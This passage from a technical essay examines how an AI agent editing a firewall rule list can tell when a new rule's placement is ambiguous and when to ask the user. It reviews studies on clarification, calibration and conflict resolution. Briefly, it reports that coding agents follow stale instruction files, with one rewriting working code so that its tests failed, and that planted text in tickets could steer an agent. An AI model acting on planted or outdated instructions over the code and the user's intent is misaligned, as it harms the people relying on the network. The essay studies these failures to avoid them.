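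A more recent test did use first match. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave models a made-up gateway with eight blocking rules and 100 requests that it had blocked, each for at least two valid reasons. The models then explained why the gateway had blocked each request. Five open models named the first matching rule's reason in only 36% to 59% of their explanations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 95%.

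Arunkumar V also reversed the order of the rules. Haiku's most frequent explanation then changed in 92% of cases, as it should under first match. For the open models, it changed in 9% to 47%. The explanation they gave most often was a rule about sending data to unknown domains, which did not fire first in any of the 100 cases. They seem to have picked the most striking rule that matched, largely regardless of its position.

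The five open models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form without extended reasoning. The prompt asked for an explanation, not the deciding rule, so naming another matching rule wasn't strictly a mistake. The test left out the newest frontier models, but Arunkumar V tested these on seven other rule systems, where several independent reasons could each lead to a denial. A good explanation had to mention enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol managed this in 99% of denials that had several reasons. But with four or more independent reasons, the five frontier models averaged 84%. Most of those runs used low reasoning effort, and two of the three models rerun at high effort improved clearly. Even strong models can apparently overlook some matching rules when there are many.

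On simpler material, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes when judging whether each of 500 sets of network requirements contained a contradiction (Masood and Nofal, 2026, *Can You Check That?*). The best small model scored 84%. The requirements were plain sentences, such as one stating that Geneva can reach an address block and another stating that it can't. They had no order, and the contradictions the paper describes concern exactly the same block, so the models didn't have to work out partial overlaps. A 43-line program caught the explicit contradictions.

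Models may also find collisions less reliably as rule lists get longer. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) had models turn help-desk requests into access policies. The best model reached 96.9% accuracy in small networks, but some models fell below 20% as the networks grew. Finding collisions is a different task, but it also requires a model to pick out the relevant entries from a long configuration.

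None of these studies gave a current frontier model a long first-match list and asked for every overlap with a new rule. Such a model would very likely get the SSH list right and might do well on much longer ones, but there is little reason to rely on reading when the agent can run a program that gives an exact answer in seconds. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè and Apostolaki (2026) argue that the model should translate the configuration into logical rules and a solver should draw the conclusions. In a small comparison, the solver answered four questions about a network correctly, in 5 to 34 milliseconds each. A language model given the same facts and one attempt got only the simplest question right.

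A solver's answer is reliable only if the rules were translated correctly. In Hè and Apostolaki's system, a separate component tests each translated rule against evidence from the network. The model of the network agreed with 97.4% of observations that the system hadn't used before, compared with 41% without this component. An agent that translates a firewall list can run a similar check on a smaller scale, using the kind of probes that confirm the precedence rule. If the firewall's trace shows a different rule from the one the translation predicts, the agent should correct the translation before relying on any list of conflicts.

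## Deciding whether the request leaves the placement open

A request can be clear even when the new rule conflicts with an existing one. The SSH request, for example, implies that N should take precedence over rule 4. The agent needs a way to tell such conflicts from those the request leaves open.

### Testing the SSH request

Under first match, the test has four steps:

1. List every placement for the new rule. A list of n rules has n + 1.
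2. Group the placements that treat every input alike.
3. Discard any group that contradicts the request or fails a check that the organisation already runs on its configuration.
4. Count the remaining groups. If there is more than one, the placement is ambiguous.

The SSH list has four rules, so N has five possible positions. N doesn't overlap rule 2, so it can go just above or just below that rule with the same result. The five positions therefore produce four behaviours.

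| Position of N | SSH from an ordinary address to the ordinary servers | SSH from an ordinary address to the database hosts | SSH from the blocked range to any server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above rule 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Between rules 1 and 3, on either side of rule 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Denied |
| Between rules 3 and 4 | Permitted | Denied | Denied |
| Below rule 4 | Denied | Denied | Denied |

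If N is below rule 4, SSH stays closed, which contradicts the request. The other three behaviours fit "allow SSH to the servers in 10.0.5.0/24", so the placement is ambiguous.

On a longer list, the agent doesn't have to compare every pair of positions. Moving N down past a rule changes a packet's treatment only if N matches the packet, the packet is in the rule's effective match set, and the two actions differ. The number of behaviours is therefore one more than the number of rules that N conflicts with in this way. N conflicts with rules 1, 3 and 4, which gives four behaviours. A list of 2,000 rules with a single such conflict has 2,001 positions but only two behaviours.

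An agent that skips the middle positions can miss the right one. Mondal and colleagues' Clarify prototype compares only the top and bottom of a list. On the SSH list, it would offer a choice between opening everything and changing nothing.

### A formal definition

Bilal and colleagues give a version of the test that covers a whole network. Let x be the network's current state, and let S be the set of edits that pass the organisation's policy checks and preserve its invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Path(x ⊕ Δ, s, c) is the path that traffic of class c takes from source s once edit Δ is in place, up to the point where the network delivers or drops it. The request is ambiguous if

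there are two edits Δ₁ and Δ₂ in S, and some traffic of class c from s to a destination t, for which Path(x ⊕ Δ₁, s, c) ≠ Path(x ⊕ Δ₂, s, c).

Both edits pass every check, but they handle some traffic differently. In the SSH example, Δ₁ could put N between rules 2 and 3, and Δ₂ could put it between rules 3 and 4. An SSH connection from 198.51.100.7 to 10.0.5.200 then reaches the database host after Δ₁ but is stopped at the router after Δ₂.

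The answer depends heavily on the checks that define S. Placing N below rule 4 changes nothing, so it would normally pass them all and count as a viable alternative. To prevent this, the agent should turn the request into a check, such as "SSH from an ordinary address to 10.0.5.20 must succeed". Existing checks can also narrow the choice. If the company already verifies that 203.0.113.0/24 can't reach the servers, N can't go above rule 1.

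The definition compares only paths, so it would treat two edits to a route map as equivalent if they send today's traffic the same way, even if they attach different labels to a route. For route maps, the agent should compare the full result for each route, including its labels.

### Why repeated attempts are a poor test

An agent could instead draft the edit several times and look for disagreement between the drafts. Researchers have tried this in code generation. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) treats two programs as equivalent if they give identical outputs on all valid inputs. It describes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, which classifies a task as ambiguous if the programs a model writes for it are not all equivalent in this sense.

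But a model can misread an unclear task the same way every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) give the example of a function that returns the maximum of a list containing integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, while the tests expected the largest integer. Across three models, they found such consistent errors in over 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. On deliberately underspecified versions of the tasks, the rate rose to over 50%.

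Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, repeated drafts only show which reading a model tends to choose. If an agent drafts the SSH edit ten times and puts N at the top each time, it has learned nothing about the database hosts. A rule list has a limited number of placements, so the agent can go through them all instead.

### When a single position is enough

The user may want an outcome that no position of N can produce. N conflicts with three rules and could win or lose each conflict, which makes eight combinations. The five positions produce only four of them.

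Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, the published version of their paper on Clarify, set out when one inserted rule is enough. Let M(r) be the rule that decides input r now, and M′(r) the rule that should decide it after the edit. Three conditions must hold:

1. For every input r, M′(r) is either M(r) or the new rule N.
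2. If M′(r) = N, then N matches r.
3. If N matches both r and r′, and r should stay with its current rule while r′ should go to N, then M(r) ≤ M(r′), where ≤ compares positions in the list.

The formula in the ordering condition is slightly wrong. Its ≤ allows the same rule to decide both inputs, but Mondal and colleagues write in their explanation that the rule for r "must come before" the rule for r′, so that N fits between them. That requires M(r) < M(r′).

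The difference matters when the user wants to split traffic that a single rule now decides. Suppose SSH should open to the ordinary servers and to 10.0.5.200, but not to the other database hosts. Rule 3 decides SSH from ordinary addresses to both 10.0.5.200 and its neighbour 10.0.5.201. The printed condition holds for this intent, because 3 ≤ 3. But N would have to be above rule 3 to open the first host and below it to keep the second closed, so no position works. With strict order, the condition correctly fails.

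If the strict version holds, the agent can insert N just below the lowest rule that should still decide any of the packets N matches. Rules further down currently decide all the packets N should take over, so those packets will reach N first.

The conditions specify which rule decides each input, but users care about the action. If an existing rule already permits some of the SSH traffic, it doesn't matter whether that rule or N decides it. The agent should therefore apply the ordering condition only to inputs that N and the current rule would treat differently.

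#### An intent that needs an extra rule

Suppose the blocked range belongs to a contractor who now needs SSH to the ordinary servers, while the database hosts must stay closed to everyone. N would have to go above rule 1 to let the contractor in and below rule 3 to protect the databases, so no position works.

Moving rule 3 to the top would make room for N below it, but would also cut off the web connections to the databases that rule 2 permits. A safer solution is to add a second rule:

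P. Deny TCP from anywhere to 10.0.5.128/25, port 22.

The order is then P, N, 1, 2, 3, 4. P keeps SSH to the databases closed, N opens it to the other servers, and rule 1 still blocks the rest of the contractor's traffic. Web connections to the databases keep working because P covers only port 22.

Ding and colleagues designed Xumi to generate rules like P automatically. Once operators describe the traffic to leave alone, Xumi writes a "protect" rule with the opposite action and puts it above the new rule. The description can be broad, such as "all HTTP traffic", because Xumi narrows it to the connections in conflict.

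In this example, the agent could also do without P by narrowing N to 10.0.5.0/25 and putting it at the top. One narrowed rule is enough because the databases fill exactly half of the address block. If only 10.0.5.200 needed protection, the agent would have to split N into eight rules to exclude it, and a protect rule would be simpler.

#### Several rules in a row

Mondal and colleagues warn that inserting rules one after another can leave a later rule with no valid position, even if each rule has one when considered separately. Suppose the agent has put N between rules 1 and 2, and the user then asks it to block everything from 198.51.100.0/24 except web connections. The new deny has to go below rule 2 to spare the web connections and above N to stop SSH. No position satisfies both requirements, because N is above rule 2.

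The deny would fit between rule 2 and N if N were between rules 2 and 3. The agent can move N there without changing any outcome, because that position and N's current one were equivalent when the agent chose between them. It can then add the deny.

### Evidence in the wording and the surrounding files

The agent can use context as well as the user's sentence. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine the intended actions. So the same SSH request could be clear at one company and ambiguous at another that keeps poorer records.

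The request in the SSH example doesn't settle whether to allow access from the blocked range or whether to allow access to the databases. The agent may need separate evidence for each.

| Evidence | Example that would help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | "Including the databases" puts N above rule 3 | People write "all the servers" without knowing which hosts are in the block |
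| Comment | "Abuse block, no exceptions" beside rule 1 keeps N below it | The reason for the block may have gone |
| Section heading | "Blocked sources, keep first" above rule 1 keeps N below it | "Public services" above rule 2 would draw N to a position that opens the databases |
| Ticket | A request for rule 3 "to stop logins to the databases" puts N below it | A later ticket may have reversed the decision |
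| Test | A test that expects SSH to 10.0.5.200 to fail puts N below rule 3 | Someone may have generated the test from the old configuration, accidents included |
| Written policy | "No direct logins to database hosts" puts N below rule 3 | The policy may be out of date or have exceptions recorded elsewhere |

Imperfect evidence can be enough to decide where N goes. Suppose a comment beside rule 3 reads "no access to databases". Rule 2 already allows web connections to them, so either the list is wrong or the author was thinking only of logins. Either way, SSH to the databases should stay blocked, so N belongs below rule 3. But if a ticket asks for SSH to the databases and a policy bans it, the placement remains open.

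The agent should trust some sources more than others. Bilal and colleagues treat machine-readable policies and signed configuration baselines as authoritative, tickets and runbooks (written operating procedures) as advisory, and chat logs and outside documents as untrusted. The agent can use untrusted sources to form a hypothesis, but should check it independently before making a change. It should also be careful with tickets, because anyone who can write in one may be able to plant instructions for it. Even authoritative sources go out of date, so the agent should note the date, version and origin of whatever it relies on.

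A passing test suite may also be uninformative. If every test concerns web traffic, the suite will pass with N in any of the five positions. The agent can check for this by running the suite on one placement from each remaining group. A test helps to choose between the groups only if it passes for some and fails for others.

#### Outdated instructions and false comments

Agents tend to trust written guidance too much. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file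 in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

If an instruction file beside the SSH list contained the line "new permits go at the top", an agent might well obey it, even if someone wrote that line before rule 1 existed. Such files often go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites an analysis of 356 repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files with possibly outdated references to code.

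Xu and Wu largely fixed the problem with one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. In all 40 projects, the documentation was out of date. The same instruction would be risky for a firewall, because the security policy may be current and the rule list wrong.

Their distinction between descriptions and rules is more useful here. "The databases are in 10.0.5.128/25" is a description, which the agent can check against an inventory. "Nobody logs in to the databases directly" is a rule for people to follow, and a configuration that breaks it doesn't prove that the rule has lapsed.

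Comments can also mislead an agent about what the existing rules do. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false comments to programs and asked 17 models to predict the output. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on average. These models are now old, and the reasoning models in the study coped better with most such distractions. An agent can avoid the problem by working out how the rules would behave under each placement from the conditions and actions alone, and only then using comments to choose between placements.

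### Deleting, widening and reordering rules

The same test works for other edits if the agent lists candidate edits instead of positions. Clarify can't yet delete or modify rules, so Mondal and colleagues didn't test these cases.

When an agent deletes a rule, the packets that rule decided pass to the rules below it. Suppose the user asks the agent to "stop blocking 203.0.113.0/24" in the original four-rule list. Deleting rule 1 lets that range reach the web servers through rule 2, but also lets it make web connections to the database hosts. The user may want both changes or only access to the web servers. If the request is to "unblock the databases", deleting rule 3 has no effect, because rule 4 denies the same packets. The agent should discard that edit, even though it looks obvious.

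Deleting part of a rule's condition can make the rule match more. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, describe how this happened at Cloudflare. The company wanted its Miami router to stop announcing routes for a data centre in Bogotá. Its automation removed the list of Bogotá addresses from several terms in the routing policies but left the terms in place. In some of them, the only remaining condition was that the route be "internal", which matched every route that Cloudflare shared within its network.

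For 25 minutes, the router announced extra routes to other networks, which then sent it traffic it wasn't meant to carry. The diff contained only deleted lines, and Herdes and Strickx admit that it looked innocent at a glance. The request was clear, since nobody wanted to announce more routes. Comparing the routes announced before and after the edit would have prevented the mistake.

Widening a rule affects the added inputs just as a new rule next to it would. If the user asks to open port 80 as well as port 443, the agent could add port 80 to rule 2. Rule 2 is above rule 3, so this would open port 80 on the database hosts too. A separate permit below rule 3 would open it only on the ordinary servers. Both edits fit the request, so the agent has to treat adding the port to the existing rule as one of several placements.

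Reordering can change the list's behaviour even when the user doesn't want it to. Suppose the user asks the agent to "tidy the list by putting the two TCP denies together". If the agent moves rule 3 up next to rule 1, web connections to the databases stop working. If it moves rule 1 down next to rule 3, the blocked range can reach the web servers. No order puts the two rules side by side and leaves every outcome unchanged, so the agent should leave the list as it is and tell the user why.

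## Deciding whether to ask the user or go ahead

When more than one placement fits the request, the agent can ask the user to choose or choose itself. Three possible behaviours remain for the SSH request. All three open SSH to the ordinary servers, but they differ in how they handle the database hosts and the blocked range.

### Four positions

Bilal and colleagues want the agent to ask whenever a request is ambiguous by their definition, and not "pick a reasonable default". The best argument for this is that the checks are the organisation's written requirements for its network. If they don't settle the matter, the agent would be making policy by choosing a default.

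But their definition doesn't account for the stakes. It applies equally to an administrator's login to a database and to a connection that nobody has ever made. If an agent made 200 edits a day and asked a two-minute question about each, answering would take someone almost seven hours. That person would probably soon stop reading the questions carefully.

Ding and colleagues argue against any fixed criterion for resolving conflicts, because which rule should win depends on "many idiosyncrasies such as business considerations". A bank and a university could have the same four rules and want N in different places. Xumi therefore leaves the choice to operators. But it puts new rules at the top, so when an operator names no traffic to protect, the new rule wins, which is itself a fixed criterion.

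The agent could instead follow a convention, such as "deny beats allow", and report what it did. This is quick and predictable, and an organisation can choose the convention in advance. But the approach only works if someone reads the report, and a user whose login succeeds has little reason to.

Finally, the agent could ask only when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the inconvenience of answering a question. This is the best starting point because it considers both the stakes and the user's time, but the agent may not have the numbers it needs to make the comparison.

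### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's preferred placement is wrong, L the cost of that mistake and c the cost of a question. The agent should ask if

p × L > c.

Suppose a wrong placement would waste four hours and asking the user would take two minutes. If the placement has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.3 × 240 = 72 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even chance is 2/240, or about 0.8%.

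This assumes that the user always answers correctly. If 5% of answers are wrong, asking in the 30% case saves (0.30 − 0.05) × 240 = 60 minutes. The agent should still ask, but asking may not be worthwhile when the user can't answer reliably.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want, and U(θ, a) measures how well action a would serve it. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

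V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over θ.

To evaluate a question, the agent works out how well it could do after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is this average minus V(b). If at least one question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it, the agent asks the one with the largest difference between the two. A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does, so the agent needn't ask, for instance, whether N should go above or below rule 2.

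Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, but a single threshold can't reflect differences in stakes, such as a correct diagnosis being worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. In all these tasks a wrong choice only lowered the score, whereas an opening in a firewall can cause damage for months.

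### Unequal harms, reversibility and lockout

A single value for L doesn't reflect that some mistakes are much worse than others. If N goes below rule 3 and the user wanted access to the databases, a login fails and the user comes back. Suppose the user loses 15 minutes as a result. If N goes above rule 3 and the user didn't want that, the databases are open until somebody notices. Suppose the user then loses 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. The best choice then depends on how likely the user is to want the databases open.

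| Probability that the user wants the databases open | Expected cost of leaving them closed | Expected cost of opening them | Best choice if a question costs 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 minutes | 2,850 minutes | Leave closed and report |
| 30% | 4.5 minutes | 2,100 minutes | Ask |
| 90% | 13.5 minutes | 300 minutes | Ask |
| 99.95% | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Open and report |

With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever the probability is between about 13% and 99.93%. It can leave the databases closed without asking on fairly modest evidence, but it needs near certainty to open them.

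Blocking too much can do at least as much harm as allowing too much. Cloudflare's 2022 outage happened because a rule rejected routes it should never have been applied to.

Being able to undo an edit reduces the harm a mistake can do, but often by less than it seems. An agent can restore the old list in seconds, but that won't help if someone has already copied a database while the faulty list was active. L should therefore include any harm that could happen before someone notices the mistake.

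Some mistakes also block the access needed to fix them. Suppose an administrator who is working from home asks the agent to "block SSH from outside". If the agent puts the new deny rule above the rule that permits the administrator's own address, the administrator can no longer log in to reverse the change, and the agent may lose access too. Someone may then have to drive to the data centre to fix it.

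The drawbacks of asking a question also vary. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, lists three: the interruption, the delay and the loss of trust if the agent asks too much. Two minutes may be about right for a user at the keyboard. If the user has left for the weekend and an urgent repair depends on the edit, the delay could do more harm than a mistake. Ding and colleagues cite a report from Alibaba that deploying one new intent in its cloud network can take about a week, so a short question would hardly matter there.

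Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score for deciding whether an agent may apply an edit Δ without approval:

Risk(Δ) = α Blast(Δ) + β Novelty(Δ) + γ (1 − Coverage(Δ)).

Blast is the edit's potential impact, Novelty is its distance from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is how well the tests exercise the lines it touches. The agent may go ahead only if the edit passes every check and the score is below the limit for the agent's level of authority. Each organisation chooses the weights α, β and γ. Coverage is the most useful term for the SSH request, because it is low if no test tries an SSH connection to a database host.

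### Why the model's own probability is the weak input

An organisation can estimate L and c from past incidents and working hours. Estimating p is harder, and the obvious source, the model's own confidence, is unreliable.

Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, had a small fine-tuned Llama model write up to 30 drafts of a switch command for each request and used agreement among the drafts to measure confidence. When the model didn't have a template for the command, only 19% to 24% of its drafts were correct, and with 30 drafts, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 0.56 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores still helped rank drafts by risk, so a reviewer with limited time could start with the riskiest. But comparing drafts can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, as with repeated drafts of the SSH edit.

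Asking a model how confident it is has a similar problem. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking and found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match its stated confidence to its eventual success in a simulated household, which reduced the average error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

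Larger and newer models may do better than this. But an error of 0.12 is about 14 times the 0.8% break-even point in the four-hour example, which is far too large for an agent to tell a 0.5% risk from a 3% one. It is safer for the agent to calculate the break-even point first and then check whether outside evidence puts p below it. A current policy on database logins could be enough evidence, but a high confidence score isn't.

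The agent can also estimate what the user wants from past answers. If users chose to keep a protected group of hosts closed in 58 of 60 similar requests, the chance that the next user wants it open is probably around 3%. Based on the figures in the table, the agent could then leave the databases closed and say so.

### Conventions as substitutes for an answer

Here is what some common conventions would do with N.

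| Convention | N against rule 1 (blocked range) | N against rule 3 (databases) | N against rule 4 (everything) | Placement of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific beats general | No answer | No answer | N wins | Anywhere above rule 4 |
| Deny beats allow | Rule 1 wins | Rule 3 wins | Rule 4 wins | Below rule 4, so SSH stays closed |
| Newest beats oldest | N wins | N wins | N wins | Above rule 1, so SSH opens everywhere |
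| Specific beats general; if that fails, deny beats allow | Rule 1 wins | Rule 3 wins | N wins | Between rules 3 and 4 |

Specificity settles only the conflict with rule 4, whose resolution was never in doubt. "Deny beats allow" blocks what the user asked for, and "newest beats oldest" opens the databases and admits the blocked range. The combination in the last row gives a cautious placement that still does what the user asked.

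Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011), in *More than skin deep*, tested this combination in a study of 54 students in technical subjects who had never worked as system administrators. An earlier report, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (2009), describes the study in more detail. The students set file permissions for an imaginary music department with about 500 users and groups. Eighteen used the combination. Another 18 used the same interface with the Windows file permission method, in which a deny wins if the conflicting rules differ only in the people they cover. The remaining 18 used the ordinary Windows interface.

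The table shows the share of participants in the first two groups who completed each task correctly.

| Task | Specificity, then deny | Windows method |
|---|---|---|
| Charles joins a group that is denied some files but should keep his own access | 56% | 6% |
| Kent joins a group that is denied some files and should lose his own access | 50% | 88% |
| Lance should have no access, although one of his groups may read a file | 94% | 39% |
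| Adria should have access, although a rule denies her the folder | 61% | 83% |
| Jana should have access, although one of her groups is denied it | 89% | 11% |
| Pablo should have access, although one of his groups is denied it | 72% | 22% |

The differences were statistically significant in every task except Adria's. The largest, 78 percentage points, was in Jana's. Across all six tasks, participants were right 70.4% of the time with the combination and 41.7% with the Windows method.

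The combination did worst in Kent's task. He had been demoted, but his older individual permissions were more specific than the group's deny, so they stayed in force. A firewall could have the same problem. If a user asks to "block SSH to the servers" and an old rule permits it to one of them, that server stays open because the old rule is more specific. The convention is therefore risky when a request is meant to take access away.

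In Jana's task, many participants using the Windows method gave her a personal permission and assumed they had finished, although the group's deny still overrode it. This suggests people expect a rule written for a particular case to take effect. A user who asks for SSH will probably expect it to work despite rule 4. The study doesn't show whether the same user would expect N to override rule 3, since neither rule is more specific than the other. Reeder and colleagues let the deny win in such cases for safety, not because they had found that people prefer it.

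They also had no data on how often each kind of task comes up in practice, and the average over the six depends on that. An organisation could reasonably adopt the combination as its written default for requests to grant access, but an agent shouldn't adopt it on its own initiative and treat the result as the user's decision.

### How often agents ask

Pu and colleagues removed details from the instructions for tasks that agents could at least partly complete, producing 285 incomplete versions. In 121 of these, agents always failed without the missing detail, while in 70 they reliably worked it out for themselves. The agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows how often they asked at least one question.

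| Model | Tool use | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked too many questions. Asking raised its success rate in the tool-use tasks by 32 percentage points, but Sonnet 4.5 gained just as much with fewer questions. The Gemini models were the most likely to ask too few.

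Pu and colleagues changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions with one sentence in its instructions. In 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when told that its user was a busy executive, 186 under the original instructions, and 266 when told that the user was waiting to help. Questions also improved its results less when the user was described as an executive. An operator who tells a firewall agent not to bother people should therefore expect it to guess more often.

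These models are no longer current, and Pu and colleagues left out requests with several valid interpretations, which is the kind of request the SSH one is. An agent that doesn't know which file to open may get stuck and ask, but it can write a valid rule and finish the job without knowing N's priority. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording, such as "the file", often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. "The servers in 10.0.5.0/24" sounds complete, so agents may well ask too little about placement. The exact placement test is a better way to decide when to ask than the model's impression of whether the request is clear.

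### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied timing by giving agents the missing information at set points during a task. They tested four models on 84 incomplete tasks, in over 6,000 runs.

Information about the goal helped most at the start. In the tool-use tasks, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they received it 10% of the way through, 50% if they received it 30% of the way through, and 40% if they never received it. Details about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost value more slowly.

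A rule's priority is closest to what Gulati and colleagues call a constraint. In the coding tasks, agents succeeded 81% of the time when they received a missing constraint early, 68% when they received it near the end, and 56% when they never received it. Even a late answer therefore helped, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Still, Gulati and colleagues recommend supplying constraints before work begins.

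When agents decided for themselves whether to ask the user, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash in none of 100. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the session for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet 4.5.

An agent can read a rule list and compare placements for a new rule without changing anything. It should ask the user after that analysis and before the first edit. If it asked earlier, it couldn't tell the user which connections depend on the answer. If it has several rules to add, it should work out all their placements before asking about any of them.

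### Training agents to ask

Prompts alone often don't make a model selective about when to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous. With one prompt, the model asked for clarification every time. With another, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

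The CIGAsk training method rewards a model for asking about ambiguous questions and penalises it for not asking about them or for asking about clear ones. A separate reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. This discourages vague requests for "more details". After training, the model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones.

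That is a large improvement, but only 16% of the questions in this dataset were ambiguous. At that rate, about 61% of the trained model's requests for clarification would still be unnecessary. If most rule edits are also unambiguous, a firewall agent with the same error rates would annoy its users.

CIGAsk needs training examples labelled as ambiguous or clear. The placement test could label many rule-list examples automatically, but a person would have to judge those that depend on comments or tickets. Nobody has tested CIGAsk on rule lists.

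Two other studies suggest that asking better questions helps more than asking more of them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small model that asked questions for a customer-service agent. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task and the success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 and the success rate rose to 17.8%.

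Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded a model for asking about information that was relevant and that the user could realistically provide. The model matched GPT-5's results on coding tasks while asking 41% fewer questions. With a rule list, the person who made the request may not be the one who can answer. A developer who wants SSH may not know why rule 3 exists, so the agent should ask whoever is responsible for the databases.

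### Choosing what to do

If nobody can answer, the agent may still be able to do part of the job. With N between rules 3 and 4, the list opens only the SSH connections that all three remaining behaviours would open. The databases and the blocked range stay as they were, and the agent can move N up later if the user wants more. The agent needs advance permission to apply an edit without an answer. Otherwise it should draft the edit for approval, as in the system built by Wessner and colleagues, which sends proposed changes to the people responsible for the affected policies.

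The conditions in this table can overlap, so the agent should read it from the top and use the first row that fits.

| Situation | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request breaks a policy that the user has no authority to change | Refuse, and name someone who can change it | A developer asks for SSH to the databases, which the security policy forbids |
| The edit could cut off administrators, or depends on a precedence rule that the agent can't confirm | Prepare a draft only | A new deny might block the administrator's own login |
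| Only one behaviour fits the request, the checks and reliable records | Proceed and report | Current policies forbid direct database logins and any access from the blocked range, so N goes between rules 3 and 4 |
| Several behaviours fit, but one leaves the disputed traffic unchanged, and its expected cost is lower than that of a question | Proceed with that one and report | Past answers make it very unlikely that the user wants the databases or the blocked range included |
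| Several behaviours fit and nobody can answer in time | Prepare a draft; apply only the undisputed part, and only with advance permission | The request comes from a scheduled job at night |
| Several behaviours fit and someone can answer | Ask before editing | Nothing on record shows whether "the servers" include the databases |

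## Asking a question whose answer fixes the placement

"Where should this rule go?" is a poor question for an agent to ask, because the user can't answer it without doing the agent's work. To choose "at the top", the user needs to know that the router uses first match, what the existing rules cover and which of them N would override.

Even people who write rules themselves get positions wrong. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) describes an iptables configuration whose author had apparently confused `-I` with `-A`, so later rules could never apply. *Automated Repair By Example for Firewalls* (Hallahan, Zhai and Piskac, 2017) recreates a case from an online forum in which an administrator added a rule at the end of a list to drop traffic from one address, but the traffic kept arriving.

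### Asking about a connection

Users may not know the list, but they usually know who should be able to log in to what. The agent can therefore show them a distinguishing example, a concrete input that two candidate placements treat differently, and ask what should happen to it. Two such questions are enough for the SSH request:

> Should SSH logins to the database hosts work, for example from 198.51.100.7 to 10.0.5.200? The router blocks them now.

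> 203.0.113.9 is in a range that the router blocks. Should it be able to log in over SSH to the ordinary server 10.0.5.20?

If the answer to the first question is no, N goes between rules 3 and 4. If it is yes, the answer to the second question determines whether N goes above rule 1 or between rules 1 and 3.

SSH from 203.0.113.9 to 10.0.5.200 would be a bad example to ask the user about, because it matches both rule 1 and rule 3. A user who refuses it might object to the source, the destination or both. To ask about rule 3, the agent needs a packet that matches N and that rule 3 decides, so the packet has to come from outside the blocked range. To ask about rule 1, the agent should pick a destination that nobody disputes.

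### Earlier uses of the idea

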